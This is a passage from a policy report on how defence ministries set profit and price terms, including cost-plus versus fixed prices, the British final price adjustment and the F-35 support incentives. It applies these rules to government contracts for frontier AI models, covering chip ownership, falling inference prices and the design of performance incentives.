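| Contract type risk, cost-plus with a fixed fee | 0.5% | 0–1% | Contract cost |
| Equipment used on the contract | 17.5% | 10–25% | Value of the equipment |
| Cost efficiency | At officials' discretion | Up to 4% | Contract cost |

Performance risk covers the technical difficulty of the work and how hard it is to manage and keep within cost. Suppose a company does ordinary work that costs $100 million under a fixed-price contract, without government financing, and uses $10 million of equipment. The normal profit target is $5 million for performance risk, $5 million for the contract type and $1.75 million for the equipment, or 11.75% of cost. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the target drops to 7.25%.

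The American profit rates are targets for the government's negotiators, and the supplier can hold out for more. The British rate has a legal status that these targets lack, because the SSRO can change the price if it rules that an adjustment to the rate breaks the regulations.

A developer would want the higher profit range for innovative technology, but that range does not cover work whose main product is a study or technical report. An adapted model might therefore qualify, while the seminars and risk forecasts in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements probably would not. This is hypothetical for now, because the agreements are outside the normal procurement rules.

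Congress has also limited the fee in cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts to 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for experimental, developmental or research work. For architects and engineers designing public works, the limit is 6% of the estimated construction cost. A training run that the government commissioned as research would probably come under the 15% limit. Because these limits are in statute, regulators cannot remove them by rewriting the regulations. The limits do not apply to fixed-price contracts, where a supplier that spends less than it estimated can earn far more, as Ferranti did.

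### Chips owned and chips rented

No government has published a profit calculation for a frontier AI developer, so the applications to AI below are inferences. They show that the calculated profit depends heavily on who owns the chips.

A developer that runs its models in its own data centres might have capital employed of four times its yearly cost, all of it fixed. At 4.05%, capital servicing alone would add 16.2 percentage points to its profit rate under the British formula, bringing the total to 25.3% with the baseline and no other adjustments.

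A developer that rents its computing by the hour has almost no fixed capital. If its offices and laptops are worth 5% of its yearly cost, they add 0.2 points. If customers also pay for subscriptions a year in advance, its working capital may be negative, and the adjustment could fall below zero.

It does not follow that the ministry pays less when the developer rents. The cloud company owns the chips instead, and its return on them is already in the rent. Suppose the cloud company has the same costs as the first developer and earns the same 25.3% on them:

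| | Developer owns the chips | Developer rents the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the chips | £100m | £100m |
| Cloud company's profit | none | £25.3m |
| Developer's allowable costs | £100m | £125.3m |
| Developer's profit rate | 25.3% | 9.1% |
| Developer's profit | £25.3m | £11.4m |
| Price to the ministry | £125.3m | £136.7m |

The second developer earns less than half as much, but the ministry pays £11.4 million more, because it pays a profit to each company. A cloud company with better machines or larger discounts could close that gap.

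A ratio of four is also high for a settled business. Suppose chips cost £500 million and last five years. They lose £100 million of value each year and are worth £250 million on average. If electricity, buildings and staff cost another £100 million a year, capital employed is 1.25 times yearly cost and the adjustment is about 5 points. A developer would get near four only while building data centres well ahead of its sales, as some are now doing.

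Officials should therefore ask which assets the contract uses. The regulations allow a return on capital that the supplier employs to enable it to perform the contract, and a half-built data centre does not yet help it do so. If £275 million of the first developer's £400 million were still under construction, excluding it would cut the adjustment from 16.2 points to 5.1 and the price by about £11.1 million. The usual shortcut would not show this difference because it applies the average for the whole business unit. The guidance lets the two sides agree exceptional changes when the accounts give a misleading result, but it does not cover a company growing this fast.

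Accounting choices also affect profit. Under international standards, a company that leases specific machines for several years normally records them as an asset, while one that buys computing from a shared pool does not, so two developers using the same chips could report very different amounts of capital. A trained model could earn $81 million a year in capital servicing across all its customers if the developer records its $2 billion training run as an asset, but nothing if the developer treats the run as an expense. The guidance excludes goodwill and brands acquired by buying other companies, but its list of examples does not mention models that a company trained itself.

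The American guidelines would widen the gap. Their normal rate of profit on equipment is 17.5%, so if the first developer's capital were all equipment, its target profit would be 70% of cost before any allowance for risk. Officials can use another method, with senior approval, if the guidelines give an unreasonable result, and they would almost certainly have to here.

### Profit for a company that loses money

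OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Those figures imply that it spent about $20.9 billion, of which its customers covered 48%. Adjusted losses usually leave out costs such as share-based pay, so its full costs were probably higher.

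If OpenAI had charged every customer the British formula price on all of that spending, with only the baseline profit, it would have taken in $22.8 billion, which would have required prices 2.3 times as high. A ministry that paid its full share of such a developer's costs plus a normal profit could pay more than double what a bank pays for the same service.

Neither country's rules count a developer's losses elsewhere towards the price, so the developer cannot use them to justify a higher profit. By the same principle, a developer's lack of profit from the public is no reason to deny it profit from the state. A contract with no profit would also give the developer little reason to assign good engineers to it.

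A developer's profit depends on whether officials count training as a cost. Suppose it costs a developer $10 million to serve an agency for a year, the agency's share of training costs is $5 million, and a commercial customer would pay $14 million for the same use. If only the cost of serving counts, the commercial price gives the developer a profit of $4 million, or 40% of that cost. If training counts too, the developer loses $1 million. At the baseline rate, the British formula gives a price of $10.9 million without training and $16.4 million with it. That difference of about $5.5 million is far larger than the effect of the risk adjustment, which could move the higher price by no more than about $340,000 either way.

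A sensible rule would be to pay the formula price, including an agreed share of training costs, or the commercial price if that is lower. In this example the agency would pay $14 million. The developer would recover its serving costs and most of the training share, and it would have no grounds for complaint, since it accepts the same terms from other customers. The agency has no reason to refuse the commercial price even if it is low only because investors are covering the losses, since every other customer receives the same subsidy. If the developer later raised its prices, the agency's ceiling would rise too.

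The rule fails when a model has no commercial equivalent. Officials could then start from the commercial price of the most similar ordinary model, add the cost of adapting and isolating it, and allow the normal profit only on that added cost. This would keep most of the price tied to the market.

A higher profit rate would do little to keep a failing supplier in business. The baseline profit on $15 million of costs is about $1.4 million, while OpenAI's adjusted loss was more than $100 million a day. A ministry worried that its supplier might collapse needs a contractual right to keep using the model.

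The proposed innovation uplift could have a large effect on AI contracts. Frontier developers train models at their own expense, without a guaranteed government order, which is close to how the ministry describes the companies it wants to reward. The uplift would also fill a gap in the formula, since a developer that treats its training costs as an expense earns no return on them through capital servicing. But the ministry could end up paying twice. If a developer has already charged a share of its training to the contract as an allowable cost, the ministry has reimbursed that share and the developer did not risk its own money on it. The new regulations would need to make suppliers choose between recovering a cost and claiming the uplift on it. They would also need to account for companies that sell mostly to the public. A developer that trained a model for hundreds of millions of commercial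 users took very little of its risk for the ministry's sake, so a full uplift would reward it for a decision it would have made anyway.

### Does profit on cost reward high costs?

The oldest complaint about these formulas is that they set profit as a percentage of cost, so a supplier earns more when its costs rise. Under British cost-plus pricing, officials apply the profit rate to the supplier's actual costs. At the starting rate of 6.83% for such work, a supplier that lets a £100 million job grow to £120 million earns about £1.4 million more. The United States bans this arrangement, known in its rules as cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost. American cost-plus contracts normally fix the fee in dollars at the start, so an overrun brings no extra fee. Britain has a similar option, called estimate-based fee pricing, but officials do not have to use it.

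Defenders of the percentage reply that the allowable-cost rules already stop waste, since a supplier cannot recover unreasonable costs. The rules stop only some waste, because audits rarely catch hours that a company worked but did not need.

A stronger reply applies to fixed prices, where officials apply the percentage to the estimate and not to what the supplier spends, so the complaint is about inflated estimates. Suppose a supplier expects to spend £100 million but persuades officials to accept £120 million. At the baseline rate, its profit is £30.9 million instead of £9.1 million. Of the extra £21.8 million, £20 million is the padding in the estimate and only £1.8 million comes from applying the percentage to a larger figure. Better cost data would therefore do more to solve the problem than removing the percentage. The British regulations also provide for a final price adjustment after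 some contracts finish, which is meant to protect the ministry from excessive profits and the supplier from ruinous losses.

This reply is weaker when the government places repeat orders. A supplier that cuts its costs by £10 million keeps the saving on that contract, but officials will use the lower costs to price the next one, and the supplier's profit on each later order will fall by about £0.9 million. The supplier still gains overall unless it expects a long run of orders, but the lost profit may discourage savings that are expensive to make.

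Paying profit on capital instead of cost, as the 1968 formula partly did, removes the reward for using extra labour and materials but creates one for buying extra machines. A developer that earned 4.05% a year on its chips but borrowed at a higher rate would gain little by buying more than it needed. At the American rate of 17.5%, it might gain a great deal.

Incentives can reward suppliers for cutting costs, but officials have to match them to the type of contract. Until June, the British guidance told officials not to link incentives to cost reductions at all. The revised version allows it with care. Under a fixed price, the supplier already keeps the saving, so an incentive tied only to lower costs would pay it twice for the same saving. If the ministry reimburses actual costs, it receives the saving and can afford to share some of it with the supplier.

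The second case matters for AI, where the cost of a given task can fall quickly. Suppose a ministry pays a developer £20 million a year to run a model for intelligence analysts under a cost-plus contract, with 6.83% profit on top. The developer finds that a smaller model could do the work for £10 million. Switching would save the ministry more than £10 million but cost the developer half its profit, about £0.7 million, so the developer has a reason to keep the analysts on the expensive model. An incentive of 10 percentage points would be worth £1 million on the reduced cost, more than the developer would lose. The ministry would pay about £11.7 million instead of £21.4 million, provided its own tests showed that the smaller model did the work as well.

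## Fixed, cost-plus and target prices

The profit formulas start from an estimate of cost. The type of contract determines who pays when the estimate is wrong, so it affects how hard the supplier tries to save money and how honestly it estimates.

### Who bears an overrun

Suppose a ministry and a supplier expect a job to cost £100 million and agree a profit of £10 million. Under a cost-plus contract, that profit is a fixed fee. Under a target-price contract, the two sides split any overrun or saving equally and cap the price at £120 million. The table gives the results in millions of pounds.

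| Actual cost | Fixed price: price / profit | Cost-plus: price / profit | Target price: price / profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 110 / 30 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 20 |
| 100 | 110 / 10 | 110 / 10 | 110 / 10 |
| 120 | 110 / −10 | 130 / 10 | 120 / 0 |
| 130 | 110 / −20 | 140 / 10 | 120 / −10 |

If the work costs £80 million, the supplier on a target price has saved £20 million and keeps half, which doubles its profit. If it costs £130 million, the sharing formula alone would give a price of £125 million, but the ceiling limits the price to £120 million and the supplier loses £10 million. Once costs pass £120 million, the supplier bears every extra pound, as it would under a fixed price.

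These shares determine how much effort to cut costs is worth making. Suppose a shipyard could save £4 million by reorganising a workshop, but doing so would cost it £1 million that it cannot charge to the contract, for example by taking its best managers off other work. It would gain £3 million under the fixed price and £1 million under the target price, but lose £1 million under cost-plus, so it would reorganise the workshop only under the first two.

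The same shares give the supplier a reason to inflate its cost estimate. If it expects to spend £100 million but persuades officials to accept an estimate of £120 million, it gains £20 million under the fixed price, £10 million under the target price and nothing under cost-plus with a fixed fee.

Cost-plus contracts also tempt suppliers to book costs from other work to the contract. This could be a serious problem with an AI developer, because the same chips may serve the public and an agency. Each $1 million of chip-hours that the developer wrongly books to the agency's contract raises its profit by $1 million. An agency that buys inference this way therefore needs the cluster-wide usage logs far more than one that pays a fixed price per token.

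### Letting the supplier choose

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this trade-off in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, a supplier's actual cost equals its natural cost minus its effort. The buyer can observe the actual cost, but only the supplier knows its natural cost and effort.

In a simple example, officials know that a job would cost either £90 million or £95 million with ordinary effort, and think the two equally likely. The supplier knows which figure is right. It can cut either one by working harder, but each further million is harder to save. Saving £5 million costs it £1.25 million in uncharged effort, saving £10 million costs it £5 million, and saving more than that is not worth the effort. The example ignores normal profit.

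To be sure that the supplier accepts a fixed price, officials must offer £90 million. A high-cost supplier would then spend £85 million, put in £5 million of effort and break even. A low-cost supplier would spend £80 million, put in the same effort and make a £5 million profit, only because officials do not know which kind it is. Cost-plus removes that profit, but the supplier then makes no effort to cut costs, and the ministry pays £92.5 million on average.

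Laffont and Tirole showed that the buyer can do better by offering a menu of contracts. Here the best menu is a fixed price of £87.5 million or a sharing contract that pays £46.25 million plus half the actual cost. The high-cost supplier takes the sharing contract, because it would lose £2.5 million on the fixed price. It saves £5 million, spends £90 million and receives £91.25 million, which just covers its cost and effort. The low-cost supplier makes £2.5 million either way, so a slightly higher fixed price would lead it to choose that contract. The ministry pays about £89.4 million on average.

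The sharing contract deliberately has a weaker incentive, accepting less effort from the high-cost supplier so that a low-cost supplier gains less by posing as high-cost. This halves the low-cost supplier's windfall. But the menu improves on the simple fixed price by only about £0.6 million, and officials need a good idea of the possible costs to design it.

### The ratchet effect

The menu works less well if the ministry will buy again next year. A supplier that takes the fixed price has shown that its costs are low, so officials will offer it £85 million next time and its windfall will disappear. If it takes the sharing contract, it makes the same £2.5 million this year, and officials who mistake it for a high-cost supplier will offer £90 million next year, which gives it a £5 million profit. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which a supplier holds back because officials will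 use a good result to set the next price.

Resetting prices to actual cost every year discourages investment. Suppose a new production method would cost a missile maker £12 million to introduce and save £10 million a year. If the price stays the same for three years, the company gains £18 million. If officials reset the price every year, the company keeps only the first year's £10 million saving and loses £2 million overall. It will not introduce the method, and the ministry will miss the £20 million it would have saved in the second and third years.

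Good cost reporting makes the ratchet stronger. The British database of suppliers' actual costs helps officials detect padding, but it also lets them see every saving quickly. Buyers usually protect suppliers by promising not to reopen the price for several years, so that suppliers can recover what they spent to achieve the saving.

An AI developer that runs one model for all its customers has less reason to hold back on cutting costs. If a government accounts for 1% of usage, the developer still has ample reason to make the model cheaper to run for the other 99%. The ratchet, in which savings now lead to lower contract prices later, matters for costs that only the government's contract creates, such as isolated machines and adapted models. A long fixed price does little to encourage savings on other costs, and it becomes expensive for the government when the market price is falling.

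### What the contract data show

The effect of contract type on costs is hard to measure from overruns, because officials tend to use cost-plus contracts for uncertain work, which would overrun more often under any contract. Researchers have therefore learned more about why buyers choose each type than about how it affects costs.

The best evidence on defence comes from *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020), which uses records of 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions (awards and later modifications) from 1985 to 2001. The largest suppliers merged during this period, and the five biggest firms' share of contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000. Four mergers, including Boeing's with McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed's with Martin Marietta, drove much of the increase.

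The study compared 97 categories of goods and services. Mergers sharply reduced competition where both firms had been large sellers and made little difference elsewhere. A company can gain market share by making a better product, so the economists predicted each merger's effect from the firms' market shares in the three years before it. To check that the method did not find effects where no merger had happened, they ran the same test on Lockheed Martin's planned merger with Northrop Grumman, which the government blocked.

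When two firms that each held 10% of a market merged, the share of money in that market awarded without competition or after a single bid rose by an estimated 7 percentage points, and the share in cost-plus contracts rose by 5 points. So the government had fewer suppliers and also took on more of the risk of cost overruns.

Yet Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in what the Pentagon paid. Spending and the number of contract modifications and terminations fell in the markets that became more concentrated, relative to the others. The costs of major weapons programmes changed in much the same way at merged firms as at other firms. The market data do not record quantities, so lower spending could mean the Pentagon bought less rather than paid lower prices. The comparison of major programmes is stronger evidence because it uses reported acquisition costs.

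The study attributes this result to the Pentagon's power as the main, and sometimes the only, buyer that places new orders every few years. Governments have much less of this power over frontier AI developers, which sell mostly to companies and the public. A developer that became the only supplier of some capability would have less to lose by angering a ministry than a missile maker does, so the finding on cost gives AI buyers little reassurance.

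Two studies that Carril and Duggan cite help to explain the choice of contract. Kalnins and Mayer (2004) found that buyers tend to prefer cost-plus when quality is hard to observe and costs are hard to estimate in advance. Both conditions apply to much of the Pentagon's prototype work on AI agents. Warren (2014) argued that overworked contracting officers use more cost-plus and more non-competitive contracts. This suggests that some officers choose cost-plus to save effort, since a fixed price takes more work to prepare.

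### The British final price adjustment

British law allows some fixed prices to be adjusted afterwards. Under SSRO's *Guidance on the Final Price Adjustment* (2026), the ministry and the supplier share unexpectedly high profits and losses on regulated contracts worth at least £5 million, or £50 million for subcontracts. The adjustment applies only to prices set in advance from estimated costs. The two sides ignore amounts below £250,000, and the defence secretary can exempt main contracts worth less than £50 million.

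The supplier keeps all profit up to 5 percentage points above the contract profit rate. The ministry takes 25% of the profit in the next 5 points, 50% in the 5 points after that, and 75% of any profit more than 15 points above the rate.

In the regulator's example, a supplier estimates its costs at £100 million and agrees a 10% profit, for a price of £110 million. It spends £90 million, so its profit is £20 million, or 22.2% of cost. It keeps all profit up to 15% of cost, which is £13.5 million. The ministry takes a quarter of the next £4.5 million and half of the last £2 million, or £2.125 million in all.

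The ministry shares losses in a similar way. If the price is £100 million and the supplier spends £111 million, the ministry pays a quarter of the first £5 million of the loss and half of the remaining £6 million, a total of £4.25 million. The supplier bears the other £6.75 million. A supplier that merely loses its expected profit gets no help, because sharing begins only when costs exceed the price.

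The adjustment therefore turns a fixed price into something like a target price, with a wide band in the middle where the supplier bears any overrun and keeps any saving. This gives the supplier the full incentive to make modest savings, but once its profit is more than 15 points above the agreed rate, it keeps only 25p of each further pound.

If Ferranti's work were treated as one contract, today's formula would have returned about £3.4 million to the ministry, less than the £4.25 million that Ferranti repaid under the 1964 settlement, and left the company a profit of 33%. The adjustment is now compulsory, whereas Ferranti repaid voluntarily.

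The sums could be large if an AI developer's costs fall sharply. Suppose a ministry agrees a three-year fixed price based on estimated costs of £30 million and the baseline profit rate of 9.10%, and the developer spends only £15 million. Its profit would be £17.7 million, or 118% of cost. The adjustment would return about £11.1 million, leaving the developer a profit of 44% of cost.

Any refund would come late. A supplier has up to a year after completion to report its final costs, and either side then normally has three months to ask for an adjustment. If they cannot agree, either can ask the SSRO to set the amount within two years of completion. The mechanism also does not apply to commercially priced work, which would probably include a ministry's purchase of an ordinary chatbot. For such purchases, protection against falling prices has to come from the contract itself.

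### How fast the price of inference falls

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 of the yearly fall in the price of AI range from 7% to more than 90%, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

One method tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a benchmark at a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. This is far below the top of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 9- to 900-fold, partly because the paper counts all the tokens that newer models use to reason before answering.

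Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also settled on very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold, and acknowledged that the earlier estimate had not allowed for reasoning models. In its example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December, and the cost fell about threefold. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold over the year.

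These figures apply to a buyer that switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Two economic studies of the whole market found slower falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many firms' models, and found that the price of a given capability fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and found a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of about 10% to 59%. It found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

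In both studies, the fall in prices comes almost entirely from new models. The posted price of a model already on sale hardly moves. Zhu estimated that it falls by about 7% a year, while Zhang and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, it rose by about 11% a year, because two popular models had launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. A government that has accepted an introductory price should expect the developer to raise it too.

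An agency that signs a three-year contract at $10 per million tokens and uses a trillion tokens a year pays $30 million in total. The table shows what it would have paid if its price had instead followed each estimate, assuming one price change on each anniversary.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Three-year bill |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same model | 7% | $28.0m |
| Zhu, same capability | 40% | $19.6m |
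| Zhang and colleagues, same capability | 71% | $13.7m |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cheapest model at a given score | 80–90% | $11.1m–$12.4m |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 92% | $10.8m |

The agency overpays by more than $10 million under every estimate except the one for a single model. Even a 40% fall makes a third of the bill unnecessary, so the exact rate matters less than it might seem.

A fixed token price does not fix the bill, because newer models may use more tokens on each task. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, though the data covered only 14 of the 87 cost-frontier models that Epoch's researchers had used. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. An agency that always insists on the best model may see its bill rise even as the price of last year's capability falls sharply.

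A cheaper model may also be worse at the task the agency needs it for. In July 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Luna beat GPT-5.5 on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. But on a test of recalling details from very long inputs, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. An intelligence unit that searches thousands of pages should therefore not switch to Luna, though an office that drafts letters could do so at once.

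A three-year contract that sets a price for a named model would probably outlast the model, since Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a version after about sixteen months. Unless the contract also set a price for the replacement, the two sides would have to negotiate one after the agency had built its work around the developer.

### Ways to keep the price current

Governments have three common ways to adjust a long contract as the market changes. None of the studies above tested these methods on AI contracts, so this comparison is an inference.

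**Indexation** ties the price to a published figure. It is common in defence contracts, usually to protect the supplier against inflation. British rules call a price that follows an agreed index "fixed" and one that does not move "firm". An index suits changes that neither side controls, because the supplier still keeps whatever it saves by its own effort.

It is hard to find a suitable price index for AI contracts. The list price of the contracted model barely changes. An index of chip rents would miss most of the fall in the price of a given level of capability, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of it to better algorithms. An index of price at constant capability would capture the fall, but researchers disagree on how to calculate it. Zhu obtained yearly falls equivalent to 29% to 59% from the same data, depending on how the calculation treated errors in measuring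 capability and which benchmarks it included. On a $10 million bill, that difference is worth about $3 million after one year, enough to justify a legal dispute. Some benchmarks also showed signs that models had trained on the test questions, which would make the fall look faster than it was.

**Price reopeners** require the two sides to renegotiate on a set date or after a set event, such as the launch of a cheaper model that passes the agency's tests. Officials can then use current prices, and can ask for certified cost data if the change is large enough. But the supplier will know what it would cost them to leave. The ratchet also returns, because a developer that finds a saving two months before the reopening date has a reason to wait until the new price is set. A reopener therefore needs a fallback, such as a right to end the contract without penalty if the talks fail.

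**Most-favoured-customer clauses** oblige the supplier to charge the government no more than it charges comparable customers. They require neither an index nor a cost audit. GSA's standing contracts with commercial suppliers have long included a version that ties the government's price to the price paid by an agreed customer or group of customers.

Comparable prices are hard to establish because list prices don't show the volume discounts, cheaper rates for work that can wait, and bundled credits that large companies get. The agency would need a right to inspect what similar customers pay after discounts. A clause that guarantees the government those discounts can also raise prices for everyone else, because any discount to a private customer must then go to the government too. The economist Fiona Scott Morton found in 1997 that prices of branded drugs facing generic competition rose by about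 4% after a 1990 American rule gave the Medicaid health programme drug makers' lowest prices. A government with 1% of a developer's sales would have little effect on other customers' prices, but a single clause covering every federal agency might have a larger one.

A clause that covers only one named model would also gain the agency very little, for the same reason as an index of that model's price. The agency needs a right to move to any model the developer sells, at the commercial price of that model. For the $30 million contract above, the alternatives compare as follows:

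| Contract term | Bill if capability gets 40% cheaper a year | Bill if 71% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Price never changes | $30.0m | $30.0m |
| Price follows the same model's list price | $28.0m | $28.0m |
| One reopener after 18 months, at the market price | $24.0m | $19.4m |
| Commercial price, with a right to change model | $19.6m | $13.7m |

The last row assumes the agency can switch models on each anniversary. Security testing may delay a switch, and each month's delay in the second year would cost about $0.3 million at the slower rate of decline and $0.6 million at the faster one.

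For a model adapted to military work, the agency could tie the price of ordinary inference to the commercial price of the nearest public model, and use a target price for the adaptation and the isolated machines. Those are the costs that the developer's effort on this contract can change, so it is worth giving the developer a share of any savings on them.

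## Checking that the supplier delivers

Cost audits and price terms control what the government pays, but even a complete audit of computing costs won't show whether a model gives intelligence analysts correct answers. Defence ministries use specifications, tests and payments that depend on results to check whether a product works. These tools are weaker when the supplier has no rival, and governments need to adapt them for AI models, which the supplier can change after delivery.

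### What a buyer can test and withhold

A specification sets out the design the supplier must follow, such as the thickness of a hull, or the performance it must achieve, such as the depth a submarine must reach. The choice affects who bears the risk of failure. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a dispute over a dry dock, the Supreme Court held that a contractor who follows the government's plans is not responsible if the plans prove defective. An agency that names the model, writes its instructions and chooses the documents it reads could likewise bear the risk if those choices prove defective. If it instead specifies what share of reports the system must summarise correctly, the developer carries more of the risk.

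The buyer tests a product before accepting it, as a navy does in sea trials. After acceptance, American officials can normally reject goods only for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes that amount to fraud, so accepting too early can be expensive. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), Air Force officials partly blamed the F-35's poor readiness in 2025 on new jets that the programme had accepted even though late software left them unfit for missions.

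Programme managers want their product to pass its tests, so in 1983 Congress created a separate office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon normally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on it.

A supplier that charges for each part it replaces earns more when parts break. For support work, a ministry can instead pay for availability, meaning each hour an aircraft is fit to fly.

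If the product falls short, the buyer can hold back part of the price until the supplier fixes it, or claim damages. Contracts often set the damages in advance, for example £50,000 for each week of delay. These remedies are weaker under a cost-plus contract, because the supplier usually promises only its best efforts and the buyer pays most of the cost of correcting defects. A buyer with only one possible supplier also can't take the work elsewhere, which is the strongest remedy.

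### F-35 support

Lockheed Martin supports the F-35's airframe under sole-source contracts. The Pentagon lacks much of the technical data for the aircraft, and its mechanics cannot repair serious corrosion without the contractor's help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the payments meant to keep these aircraft ready.

The F-35 programme office paid Lockheed incentive fees while the aircraft's readiness was falling. Between the 2021 and 2025 financial years, the share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%. From 2020 to 2023, the office paid Lockheed over $114 million of the roughly $269 million available in incentive fees for full readiness and parts supply.

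The programme office set the targets well below what the armed services said they needed. Lockheed could earn 40% or 50% of the readiness fee, depending on the contract, by reaching the lowest target. Officials told the auditors that Lockheed had a lot of negotiating leverage and considered the services' requirements unattainable. The officials also had to agree on one target for services and foreign partners with different needs, and sign the contract on time.

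Each quarter the two sides adjusted the measured rate for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance that the services had put off. Suppose the lowest target is 40% and the aircraft achieve 38%. If the two sides agree that the services caused the shortfall, the fee rises from nothing to 40% of the maximum. In 19 of 39 periods, an adjustment lifted the readiness rate to a level that paid a higher fee. Lockheed earned over $55 million for readiness and over $59 million for supply. The GAO estimated that it would have earned $30 million for each without the adjustments.

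The auditors found that the reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so Lockheed was not cheating. But the contract let the two sides excuse a great deal, and the government paid for readiness it did not get.

The office's records were poor too. It replaced the contract's fee formula, which officials said exaggerated performance, but never put the change in writing. The new formula saved the government an estimated $3.7 million. During the audit the office produced three versions of its fee spreadsheet.

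In 2024 the programme office stopped tying incentive payments to readiness and based them only on a measure of parts supply. It set the target at 77%, although the rate was already 76% and the previous contract had aimed for 80% to 82%. Lockheed earned just over $3 million from the incentive, about 0.2% of what it received under the contract. DoD OIG (2025), an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that the Pentagon had paid the company $1.7 billion under that contract by July 2025 and had deducted nothing for readiness below the services' minimum. The aircraft were available to fly half the time in the 2024 financial year.

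The inspector general wanted incentives in the contract that matched the services' requirements. The Pentagon refused, saying that its next contract had the right measures and that it could not alter the contract without lengthy negotiations. That contract, which runs to 2028, pays a fee for parts supply, based partly on reducing the share of aircraft that cannot fly all their missions for lack of spares. Lockheed can start earning that fee when the share falls to 38%, or about 300 aircraft in a fleet of 800, although the programme's goal is 15%.

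Officials defend the change by arguing that Lockheed can control the supply of parts but not everything that can ground a jet. This is a serious argument, because a supplier will not work harder for a result it cannot influence. But Lockheed also plans and manages much of the maintenance, and the GAO objected that the programme office can no longer hold it to account for that work. The GAO's suggestions included raising targets, penalising poor performance, or paying no incentive fees.

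A supplier can meet its targets without competition. Pratt & Whitney, which supports the F-35's engines, has done so since 2022, after fixing problems found in earlier audits, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). However, all 123 new engines it delivered in 2024 were late.

### Choosing what to reward

British suppliers can earn an incentive of up to 10 points on their profit rate, and the SSRO's tests are that the measure used should be outcome-based, measurable, agreed beforehand and of tangible benefit. British rules do not govern the F-35 contracts, but these tests help explain what went wrong with those contracts. Full readiness is an outcome that the programme office could measure, but the quarterly adjustments left much of the fee to be negotiated afterwards. Readiness also got worse, so the services gained little tangible benefit.

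Nobody has published an incentive of this kind for a frontier AI contract, so the following applications are inferences.

**A public benchmark score** is easy to measure and agree on beforehand, but it doesn't measure how well a model does the agency's work. A model can lead on most public tests and still do badly at the task an agency needs, as GPT-5.6 Luna did on recalling details from long inputs. The developer also already has strong commercial reasons to raise its public scores, so the agency would pay extra for something it was going to get free.

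Success on the agency's own secret tasks is much closer to an outcome. Officials could take 400 real questions that analysts answered last year, withhold them from the developer, and count how many the model answers correctly. Agreeing a target in advance is harder, since no sensible company would accept one for tasks it knows nothing about. The two sides can instead agree how officials will choose the tasks, how many there will be and who will mark them, and officials can show the developer some examples.

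A developer can earn an incentive payment by luck more often than officials might expect. If the payment requires a score of 82% and the model would succeed on 80% of such tasks in the long run, it has about a one in six chance of reaching 82% on a test of 400 tasks. If the agency sets a fresh test every quarter and pays for any pass, the developer has a better than even chance of being paid at least once in a year without improving the model. Larger tests and payments that rise gradually with the score would both reduce the effect of luck. Gradual payments would also make small adjustments less valuable than they were to Lockheed.

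**Service availability** is simple to measure if the agency keeps its own log of failed requests. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. The definition of "available" needs care, just as the Pentagon distinguishes aircraft that can fly at least one of their missions from those that can fly all of them. Suppose the service always answers, but is overloaded for five hours on each of 20 working days and passes requests to a smaller model during those hours. It is available all month if any answer counts, but only 86% of the month if answers from the smaller model don't.

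An incentive for availability is worthwhile where an outage would stop important work, such as analysis during a crisis. For an office chatbot, an ordinary refund for lost time would be enough. In either case, the developer will ask to exclude failures of the agency's own network. The contract should define those exclusions narrowly and specify the agency's log as the evidence.

Of the three measures, secret tasks seem the best basis for an incentive, because they test models on work the agency actually does. Availability is better as a minimum requirement, and a benchmark score is useful mainly for deciding which models to try.

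### A product that changes after delivery

When an agency uses a model over a network, the developer can alter it at any time, often without any visible sign, whereas a submarine that passes its sea trials is much the same a month later. The developer can replace the model while keeping the product name, rewrite the standing instructions the model receives before each request, tighten a filter, or reduce the computation the model spends on reasoning before it answers.

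A fixed price can reward a developer for cutting back the model's reasoning. Suppose an agency pays a flat fee for 20 million tasks a year, and the model uses 10,000 reasoning tokens on each, at a cost to the developer of $5 per million tokens. Reasoning then costs the developer $1 million a year, and halving it adds $500,000 to its profit. Results on easy tasks may not get worse at all, so users might take months to notice worse results on hard ones. If the agency pays by the token, the developer instead has an incentive to let the model reason for longer than the task needs.

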